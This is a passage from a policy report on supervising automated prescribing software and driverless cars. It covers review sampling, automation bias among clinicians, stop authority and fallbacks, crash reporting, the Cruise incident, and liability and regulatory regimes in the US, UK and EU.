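| Sampling | A random 10%, afterwards | About 3 | Rare ones |
| Remote assistance | Questions from a system at work | Depends on the busiest hour | Those the system never asks about |
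| Monitoring of totals | Daily counts and rates | One or two analysts | Single cases |

### Exceptions and samples

The 28% in the table is the share of requests that Doctronic's software escalated in its first five months. Escalated cases tend to be harder. If each took ten minutes to review, they would occupy 29 reviewers instead of nine.

Reviewing only the exceptions also depends on the software detecting the cases it handles badly. In Doctronic's results, for about 22 of every 1,000 requests, the software recommended a renewal that neither reviewing physician accepted unchanged. At that rate, a service handling 100,000 requests a month would issue about 2,200 such renewals without anyone reviewing them, though many would probably do no harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. But the company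 still saves a physician's time whenever the software doesn't escalate a case, so the state needs to monitor the escalation rate.

A random sample gives a fair estimate of common errors but often misses rare ones. Suppose 10,000 cases include ten serious errors. With a 10% sample, each error has a 90% chance of being missed, so the chance of missing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a 5% sample, the lowest that Doctronic's agreement allows in its last phase, that chance is 60%. A service would have to review about 26% of cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten.

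These figures hold only if reviewers recognize every error they see. If they miss half, the chance that a 10% sample reveals no errors rises from 35% to 60%. A service can use the same staff more effectively by checking every case in the riskiest groups, such as patients on blood thinners, and a smaller random sample of the rest. It still needs the random sample because nobody can list every risk in advance.

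### Remote assistance and totals

In remote assistance, a car's software requests guidance from a person elsewhere when it cannot determine what to do, but the software keeps control of the car. In remote driving, the person steers, which brings its own risks. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla classed a crash as a remote operator collision in a report to NHTSA.

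A fleet needs enough assistants for its busiest hour. If 1,000 cars each need a 30-second answer once an hour, nine people can handle the requests. If a power cut raises that to once every five minutes, the fleet needs 100 people. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. China's limit is three cars per person.

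Assistants also make mistakes. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted an assistant to say whether the bus's signals were on. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that federal regulators are investigating whether Waymo's software fix for school bus incidents worked. A software fix alone could not have prevented the Austin incident, so remote staff need testing and supervision too.

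Monitoring totals is the cheapest form of supervision. A service with 100,000 requests a month handles about 3,300 a day. If it normally escalates 28% of them, chance alone would move the daily figure by less than one percentage point on most days. A sudden drop to 25% would be a strong sign that something had changed, perhaps after an update. This kind of monitoring detects faults that affect many people at once, which a small team of reviewers might take days to recognize, but it would miss a single pregnant patient who received the wrong drug.

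### How often reviewers accept a wrong answer

When Utah's medical board objected to the Doctronic pilot, officials replied that a licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). That protects patients only if the physician notices when the software is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, could make that less likely.

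Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
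|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The results show that even very experienced readers can follow bad advice. They do not measure how often such errors happen in a clinic, because the researchers invented the product's suggestions and made nearly a third of the later ones wrong.

Showing reviewers the evidence behind an AI system's advice can lead them to correct some mistakes and make new ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

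When the software was wrong, physicians who had been right gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a cited source supported the software, and in 2 of 25 if they saw no support. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an approval screen full of references could make a dangerous recommendation harder to reject.

Other trials found less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI help made pathologists less accurate in only 32 of 5,264 readings (0.6%). But the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so the pathologists had few chances to be misled. Institutions should measure over-trust as a share of the AI's errors, because as a share of all cases it will look small whenever the AI is usually right.

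In a different pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts abandoned a correct judgment to follow wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure did not change that rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

Training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan of physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and those given deliberately flawed advice scored significantly lower than those given sound advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

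### When prior approval helps

In the largest review of the evidence, people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations.

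Recent medical evidence is similar. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

The same team's earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), helps explain when a human check is worthwhile. It found gains from combining people and AI when the people were better at the task, and losses when the AI was better. A reviewer who is worse than the system will, on average, spoil some of its good decisions while correcting its bad ones.

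Prior approval is therefore most useful when the reviewer has information the system lacks. A family doctor may know that a patient has started drinking heavily, but a contractor who sees only the software's summary can add little. Prior approval can also be worth a small loss of average accuracy when an error would be serious and irreversible, provided the reviewer can recognize the error in time to stop it. The experiments mostly measured average performance, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters.

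The 2026 review also found better results where people and AI divided the work than where both did the same task. The finding was exploratory and does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. A clinic could try this division by having the software check doses and drug interactions while a nurse asks the patient how they have been.

Institutions can test whether their reviewers are paying attention. Airport security services insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans and record whether screeners spot them. A prescribing service could do the same with invented patients, as long as it blocks those prescriptions from reaching a pharmacy. It should also record how long each approval takes. Cigna's doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per claim, which would have been a warning sign long before journalists found it.

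### Who may stop a system

The person who first sees a fault is often a junior employee on a night shift. If that person needs a manager's permission to stop the system, the fault continues until they get it. It is safer to let anyone on duty stop the system, but allow only a more senior person who has seen an explanation of the fault to restart it. Staff must also know that the institution will not punish them for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

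The institution should set the triggers before launch, when nobody is under pressure to keep the service running. One missed hard stop might be enough to halt a prescribing system, whereas a shopping agent might continue until refund requests double. Some triggers should work automatically, like market circuit breakers, because people can hesitate or misread the problem, as Knight Capital's staff did.

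A stop can also be partial. A service can suspend one drug, one city or one software version and keep the rest running. This makes staff more willing to act on weak evidence because they give up less by stopping.

In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat advanced AI models like powerful employees who could make mistakes or fall under an attacker's influence. He wants someone the company has authorized to be able to halt a model at any moment, even halfway through a task, and compares this control to an emergency brake (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He also wants the controls on what a model can do kept outside the model, and he doesn't want any model to check its own work.

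Microsoft sells software for controlling AI systems, so it stands to gain if companies follow this advice. The argument is still sound, because a stop button that relies on the faulty system to carry out the command may fail when someone needs it. But stopping a model mid-task can itself be dangerous if the model is steering a truck or has paid for half an order.

### What happens after a stop

A stop is safe only if something else can take over. The alternative is different for each system.

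| System | Fallback | Harm if the stop lasts | What must be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Pull over out of traffic | A blocked road | People who can reach and move the car |
| Prescribing software | Physicians decide every case | Patients run out of tablets | Enough physicians, or short emergency supplies |
| Insulin pump | A preset rate | Glucose drifts too high or low | An alarm, and a wearer who can take over |
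| Purchasing agent | No new payments | Half-finished orders | A list of open orders for a person to complete |

In late May 2026 a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building, according to local reports cited in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Those cars had a driver who was supposed to be supervising, but a driverless car has to find a safe place to stop by itself.

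In medicine, the harm from a stop is less visible. A source quoted by Medical Economics (2026) gives the example of someone who runs out of blood-pressure tablets, cannot get an appointment for three weeks and skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke or heart attack. The ACP warns that wrongly interrupting or wrongly continuing treatment can cause serious harm.

In Utah's care pathway pilots, a company has 24 hours to report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach, and physicians then immediately go back to approving every case. The service stays open, and nobody has to prove first that the software caused the harm. The office's published answers do not give a test for deciding when physicians can stop approving every case.

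The rule works easily while a pilot has a few hundred patients. A service that had grown to 100,000 prescriptions a month would suddenly need about 31 physicians, or 62 if two had to approve each prescription, as in the first stage. By then it would probably have let most of its reviewers go. A state could prevent this by capping the number of patients at what the company's reserve physicians can handle, or by arranging in advance for pharmacists to give short emergency supplies. The company should also practice the switch, because an untested fallback may fail when it is needed.

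### The federal crash-reporting order

The United States has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It covers crashes in which the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and sets two deadlines:

- **Five days after learning of the crash**, if anyone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, if an airbag went off, or if a vehicle needed towing.
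- **The 15th of the following month**, for less serious crashes that caused more than $1,000 of property damage, and for some smaller ones, such as those involving no other vehicle.

Makers of Level 2 driver assistance have to meet only the five-day deadline, and they are exempt from it if a crash's only serious result was a tow. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The reporting duty lasts three years from April 2025, when the order was issued.

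The order also counts crashes that the automated car may have contributed to without touching anything, for example by braking abruptly. It therefore covers some crashes that Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out.

The previous version required a report on the most serious crashes within one day and an update within ten. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although the agency often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly about notable crashes. These are reasonable grounds for a longer deadline if the purpose is to find defects over months, but five days is a long time to wait if an official has to decide whether a fleet should be on the road tomorrow.

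Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticizes the agency for reducing the requirements instead of strengthening them, especially the one on towed cars with driver assistance. The order also lets companies ask to keep the written account of a crash confidential. Popa reports that Tesla redacted the reasons its cars stopped in the two fatal crashes.

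A larger gap is that the order covers only crashes. It doesn't require a company to report that a car passed a school bus or blocked an ambulance unless a crash followed. Unlike in Utah's care pathway pilots, a report also doesn't automatically change what the company may do, so a robotaxi company can report a death and keep operating its cars unless a regulator intervenes.

### How Cruise lost its permit

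On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and followed its programmed fallback, which was to pull over out of traffic. That fallback suits most crashes, but the car had not detected that a person was underneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet and seriously injured her.

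Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said that the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that officials learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, but internet problems interrupted it in some meetings and nobody pointed out the dragging to the officials. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

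On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, citing danger to the public and the company's misrepresentation of its technology's safety. Cruise soon halted driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash. Its first two written reports to NHTSA had also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty for those reports, and later admitted in a criminal settlement that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

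The department could act quickly because it had the power to suspend the permits without first proving a defect. But it could not get the car's recordings independently, and it did not receive the full video until October 13, eleven days after the crash, while Cruise kept carrying passengers. Both the old one-day reporting rule and the current five-day rule rely on the company's own account of its crash. A permit could instead require the operator to hand over the complete, unedited recording within a day of any serious injury, and automatically suspend driverless operation if the operator fails to do so.

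## Deciding who answers for a machine's decision

Someone has to answer for a harmful decision even when a machine made it. Yet Cruise's 2024 penalties were for misleading a federal regulator, not for its software's decision to pull over with a woman under the driverless car.

Suppose prescribing software renews a woman's lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for 90 days without any physician seeing the renewal. A hospital doctor stopped the drug two weeks earlier because her kidneys were failing, but the records the software checks show only the old prescription. She thinks the doctor meant a different tablet, so her answers to the software don't reveal the problem. She keeps taking the lisinopril and ends up on dialysis.

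| Who might answer | The case against them | Their best reply |
|---|---|---|
| The software's maker | It chose the questions and the records to check | The software worked as designed |
| The clinic that operates it | It let the software act alone and took the fee | It bought a tested product and followed the instructions |
| The supervising physician | The prescription carries the physician's name | The physician never saw the case |
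| The clinic's owners | They profit from doing without a doctor | Shareholders normally risk only what they invested |
| The patient who used it | She gave a wrong answer | Many patients would have misunderstood |

One company can be both maker and operator, as Doctronic is. A court could order several of these people to pay, but only the physician could lose a medical license.

### Why negligence and product liability strain

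Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and harming someone as a result. If a doctor employed by the clinic had carelessly renewed the lisinopril, the clinic would normally have to pay, even if its managers had done nothing wrong. Software is not an employee and cannot be careless in the legal sense, so the patient must instead show that people at the clinic were careless in choosing or supervising the software, which is harder. A clinic could therefore reduce its liability by replacing a doctor with software that is no safer.

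Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, in many cases even if the manufacturer was careful. A brake that fails is plainly defective, but it is less clear whether software is defective if it makes one serious error in 100,000 renewals and doctors make two in the same number. US courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product or a service, and these rules generally do not apply to services.

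Courts can divide the blame when a person was involved. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its driver-assistance system, and the driver two-thirds responsible. Tesla's share, with punitive damages, came to about $243 million. If a driverless car crashes, it has no driver to share responsibility.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has warned that a person named in advance as responsible for a machine's decisions can be blamed for a system he or she barely controls. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame much as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

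The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 is the usual example. Federal investigators blamed the inattention of its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but also Uber's poor oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Supporters of naming a responsible person reply that someone who expects to answer for a system will insist on safeguards, while if no one is named, everyone in a large organization can assume that someone else is checking. This is a good argument if the named person can change the system, stop it or refuse to launch it, but Vasquez could brake without being able to redesign the car or the job.

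### Britain's authorized companies

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* moves responsibility for how a car drives itself from the person inside to a company, the "authorized self-driving entity", which is usually the manufacturer or software developer. If the car breaks traffic rules, the government can fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend the car's authorization. A car with nobody in charge also needs a licensed operator to oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

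A person at the controls while the car drives itself is the "user-in-charge". Prosecutors cannot charge this person over the way the car drives. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, or parking the car illegally and leaving it. It also ends if the car signals the user to take over and the time allowed runs out, unless the car then breaches certain safety requirements.

The crumple-zone objection still applies at the handover, because someone who has not been watching the road may have only seconds to understand it. Defendants must also prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, which could be difficult without the car's records. Lightwood (2025) told Parliament in *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework* that insurers will need timestamped data showing whether the system was active. Drivers should have a right to the same data.

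The Act treats managers more fairly because it makes them answer for reports they can check, rather than for every turn a car makes. Each company must nominate someone to be responsible for the safety information it gives regulators. That person can be prosecuted if the information is false or missing, but has a defense if they took proper care.

Compensation comes under an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) explains that the car's insurer pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim does not have to investigate the software. But the 2018 law depends on an official list of automated vehicles, and by February 2026 the government had not published one.

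Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force either. Its timetable, drawn mainly from Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026), is as follows:

- **May 15, 2026:** the permit scheme for driverless passenger services took effect, and applications for a pilot opened a week later.
- **September 9, 2026:** consultation closed on draft safety principles, which would require cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.
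- **January 7, 2027:** companies may no longer market a car to the public as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorized it as such.
- **Second half of 2027:** the government expects to bring most of the remaining provisions into force, though the date could move.

In October 2026 no European city had a fully driverless passenger service, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). No robotaxi passenger has therefore yet brought a claim under the British model. The committee also objects that the government issues the permits, while Transport for London, which runs the capital's transport, can only give or refuse consent. The committee wants Transport for London to license the services itself, as it does taxis.

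### Utah's named physicians

Utah requires a physician's name on every AI prescription, preserves patients' right to sue, and bars companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm in their terms of use, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Before enrolling anyone, a company must self-insure or buy malpractice insurance that explicitly covers decisions started by AI.

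Self-insurance is the weak part because the company promises to pay claims from its own funds, and that promise is worth little if a start-up fails, as Monarch did. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's published answers give no minimum sum. The main clauses of its signed agreement with Doctronic require adequate "financial resources" but do not mention insurance. They also require Doctronic to cover any claims against the office and the licensing division, which protects the agencies that set aside the rules from the cost.

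The office also says that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". This is hard to reconcile with the state's promise not to discipline Doctronic's named prescribers solely for serving in that role, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

Powell explains in *Associate Physician Licensing Requirements in Utah* that medical graduates without a hospital training post can work under a collaborating physician, who remains responsible for all the care they give. A physician in Utah may therefore bear more responsibility for a junior colleague's work than for software that handles far more patients.

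The protection from discipline answers much of the crumple-zone objection, since it would be unfair to punish physicians for decisions they never saw. But it also makes the physician's name on the prescription less meaningful. The state could remedy this by holding the physician responsible for the protocol and the sampling of cases, and by granting the power to suspend the software. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* warns that malpractice rules for AI decisions remain unsettled and advises providers to check their own exposure.

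### Senior managers in British finance

Since 2016, British banks have had to name the senior managers responsible for their main activities, and most other UK financial firms have had to do the same since 2019. If a firm breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for the activity involved, but they must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

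A case at the bank TSB shows how this could apply to an AI system bought from a supplier. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Bank of England's regulatory arm fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had relied on a supplier's assurances that the system was ready without checking them properly. Regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million.

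Abarca had not written the faulty software, but he could have demanded better evidence before the launch. The British regime withstands the crumple-zone objection better than Utah's because it judges managers on the steps they took and assigns responsibility to people senior enough to act. But fining a manager does not compensate a customer, who still needs a claim against the firm.

However, the standard is vague for AI. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on the assurance it expects from senior managers whose firms use AI. A manager can't explain every decision a large model makes, but can be expected to know its error rate, its operating limits and who can switch it off.

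### The EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (EUR-Lex, 2024), settles a dispute by defining software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or on its own. The new rules apply to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026.

An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers remain liable for defects introduced by updates they control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. They cannot avoid liability through their terms of use.

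Claims involving AI are hard to prove, and the directive helps claimants in two ways. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect is likely can also benefit from a presumption, which the company can try to rebut.

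The directive covers death, injury (including recognized psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover property used only for work, or purely financial losses. A worker injured by a driverless tractor could therefore claim, but a farmer whose crop it ruined could not, nor could someone wrongly refused a loan. Customers whose AI agents lose money may also need another route to compensation. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer.

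In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have filled part of this gap by making it easier to prove negligence claims involving AI, including some that product liability does not cover. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

Members of the European Parliament argued over reviving it in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers, while the center-right's Arba Kokalari considers the AI Act a complete rulebook. Her argument is weak on liability, because the AI Act lets authorities fine companies but does not itself entitle victims to compensation.

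The case for new rules is strongest for harm during testing. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said recent incidents had shown that people and businesses are not fully protected when AI companies' experiments go wrong. Under the product directive, a developer is not liable if it proves that it had neither marketed the system nor put it into service. The directive also allows only people, not companies, to claim.

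The directive places liability on companies, so it does not leave an individual to take the blame for a machine's failure. But it lacks an advantage of the British financial rules, which give particular managers a personal reason to worry about such failures.

### One wrong renewal under two laws

In this hypothetical example, the woman on dialysis has losses of $500,000. A court finds the company 50% to blame, the hospital 30% for not passing on its decision, and the patient 20%. The table compares a malpractice claim in Utah with a claim under the EU directive, assuming the company put the same software on sale in Europe in 2027.

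| | Utah | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A compulsory review panel, whose opinion binds nobody | A claim in a national court |
| What she must prove | Care fell below the professional standard and harmed her | The software was defective and harmed her |
| The company's best defense | It followed a protocol the state had accepted | Nobody could expect the software to know about a decision missing from its records |
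| What the company owes her | $250,000 | About $400,000 |

CounselStack's *78B 3 416* gives the rule on the panel. The patient could probably sue the company as well as the physician because, according to *The Law of Medical Malpractice in Utah*, the state counts corporations that provide care or cause others to provide it as health care providers. She would then need an expert to testify that a competent clinician would have asked for her hospital records. The company could reply that many doctors renew prescriptions without them and that the state decided not to require them. To win against the physician, she would have to show that the protocol or its supervision was careless.

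In Europe she could argue that people are entitled to expect prescribing software to include a direct question about whether a hospital has recently stopped any of their drugs. She could also ask the court to order the company to disclose its logs and test results. If they showed that the company knew about similar errors, her case would be much stronger.

The payments differ because in Utah each defendant pays only for its own share of the blame, so she would have to pursue the hospital separately for $150,000. Under the EU directive, another party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, and the manufacturer must try to recover the hospital's share itself. A court may reduce the award if the patient was also at fault.

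She would probably do better in Europe, but could lose in either place. A rule like Britain's for automated cars, under which an insurer pays first and argues about fault later, would suit her better than the law in either.

### What insurers accept and refuse

Injured people may depend on insurance to receive the compensation they are owed, and some insurers have sought to limit their coverage of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. A clinic's malpractice insurance could therefore cover its AI software while its general liability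 policy excludes it.

Others are selling new cover. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pay for certain claims if an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. For example, a policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Such a policy might not help with the lisinopril claim, because the software had the same blind spot from the start and did not get worse.

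Insurers fear correlated failures more than ordinary mistakes. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It will pay $10 million a year on average. If the clinics' errors are independent, it will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the clinics use the same software and one fault affects them all, the average is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion in a year. An insurer's refusal to cover a system may therefore be weak evidence of how often the system errs.

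Insurance prices are more informative where insurers have data. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade offered Tesla owners about half its usual rate per mile when they used Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving system. Lemonade is betting on fewer crashes, but the discount applies to cars with a driver, so it is little guide to the price of insuring a driverless car.

Prescribing leaves less money per decision to cover claims. Doctronic charged patients $4 per renewal, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If one renewal in a million led to a $1 million claim, the average cost would be $1 per renewal. At one in 100,000, it would be $10, more than the fee. A pilot with a few thousand renewals is too small to show which rate is right, so an insurer has to guess. States should require companies to disclose their premiums, limits and exclusions, since a high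 premium or a low limit could show what an insurer thinks of the risk.

### Licensing the software itself

Some proposals would treat the AI system as a practitioner. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, introduced in Congress by Representative David Schweikert, would let AI prescribe drugs if the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized the technology. Quarles notes that a state would also have to authorize the technology to prescribe the drug in question. The bill does not specify who would pay for a wrong prescription. A similar bill that Schweikert introduced in 2023 did not pass.

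In JAMA Internal Medicine in 2025, Eric Bressman and colleagues suggested licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors. A license would go further than the FDA's proposed competency test because it can also require supervised practice, restrict what its holder does, and end if performance declines.

Some states have limited the titles or legal status that AI can hold. Since January 2026, Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title, Quarles reports. Utah, despite its pilots, passed a law in 2024 against recognizing AI as a legal person, and its AI office says the agreements do not license AI companies to practice medicine.

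Licensing software is difficult mainly because licensing relies partly on the holder having something to lose. A doctor who loses a license loses a career, but software has no career, savings or reputation. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed. Licensed software that prescribes drugs would likewise need a company to answer for it, with enough money or insurance to pay claims and a manager who can withdraw the software.

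## Preparing the regulators

A license for prescribing software or a permit for a driverless taxi protects the public only if the regulator can refuse it, check how the holder uses it and revoke it. To do that, the regulator needs legal power, staff, access to records, a quick way to stop a system, steady funding and an agreed split of duties with other agencies. Building these takes years and happens roughly in that order.

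### Six things an outsider can check

Legal power means that the regulator can approve a system and limit what it does. An outsider can check this by finding the relevant section of the law, then looking for a case in which the regulator refused an applicant or granted less than the applicant requested, since a power that has never been used may not work. NHTSA has little power over most cars before they go on sale, but it has opened an "audit query" into Tesla's basis for certifying that its Cybercab meets every federal standard.

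The regulator also needs staff who can test the system, and headcounts are a poor guide to whether it has them. The department in charge of Cal/OSHA put the vacancy rate in enforcement at 5.8% in May 2026. The California State Auditor's *The Division of Occupational Safety and Health* puts the rate in the district offices, where inspectors work, at about 20% a month later, and adds that the agency relies heavily on temporary appointments. ISHN's *What happened to Cal/OSHA* (2026) reports an outside analysis that found 35% of field inspector posts vacant in January. The three figures count different jobs and treat temporary staff differently. It is more useful to ask how many permanent employees have tested an autonomous system themselves, and to ask for one of their test reports.

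Access to records means access to the system's own logs, including the software version and the data behind each decision, rather than a company summary. The permit should state which records the company must hand over, in what format and how soon. The regulator must also be able to read them. Cal/OSHA is not ready to handle camera recordings from a fleet of tractors, because it still relies on paper case files and cannot search them. It began work on a digital system in April 2021, but the California State Auditor reports that the launch for enforcement staff has slipped to April 2027.

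A regulator that can pause a system within hours must be able to do so at night and before anyone has proved a defect. The company can appeal afterwards. An outsider can check whether the agency is ready by asking who would sign the order at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and when the agency last practiced. The power alone is not enough, since California's Department of Motor Vehicles had it and still took 22 days to suspend Cruise.

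Regulators need funding that continues after an AI system is launched, because they will keep receiving updates and incident reports. Their budget documents show whether they have funding for next year and where it comes from. The source matters because a regulator that depends on application fees has a reason to keep applicants happy.

Agencies also need a written agreement on who acts first. The best way to check who is responsible is to ask each agency whose job it is to handle a specific fault. California has no clear answer for driverless tractors. The Cal/OSHA Standards Board (2022) noted that the Department of Motor Vehicles' rules for autonomous vehicles do not apply to farm equipment on private land. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner's office does not register, permit, inspect or inventory the machines. The office hears about new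 ones from growers, public announcements and field days. The remaining agency, Cal/OSHA, has no jurisdiction over a field with no employees in it.

### Four regulators against the list

The FDA has the strongest legal tools of the four. If a device is reasonably likely to cause serious injury or death, the agency can order an immediate halt to its distribution and use, and hold a hearing afterwards. It can also control updates in advance. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) describes "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer sets out the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new review.

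The FDA's weakness is its limited capacity. In September 2025 it had about 2,500 fewer staff than in 2023, or nearly 15% fewer, according to Sandalow and colleagues. That figure covers the whole agency, including staff who work on food and drugs, so it does not show how many people who understand AI have left. The agency has given its staff a chatbot called Elsa, built on Anthropic's Claude, which may speed up paperwork by helping them read and summarize documents but does not test devices.

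NHTSA has shrunk more. Its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* shows the equivalent of 782 full-time staff in 2025 and 590 in 2026, and requests 544 for 2027, which would be a 30% fall in two years. In February 2025 the agency dismissed three of the seven people who oversaw automated vehicles, according to a Washington Post story cited in Planetizen's *NHTSA Cuts Could Make Roads More Dangerous* (2025). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said his department had cut no safety-critical employees (Insurance Journal, 2025), but that is hard to reconcile with these dismissals.

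The remaining staff also have competing tasks. Under the budget request, the Office of Automation Safety is to work to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers", while NHTSA is also writing its driving test for software. An undated NHTSA organization chart lists the post of senior lawyer for vehicle safety standards as vacant.

NHTSA was slow before the cuts. In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency had missed its own deadlines in 33 of 35 defect investigations, according to Automotive Report's *Audit finds National Highway Traffic Safety Administration auto safety defect probes*. DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) shows that the inspector general issued 22 audit reports between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them on NHTSA. GAO (2026), Congress's auditor, has recommended that the department write a comprehensive plan for its work on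 automated vehicles.

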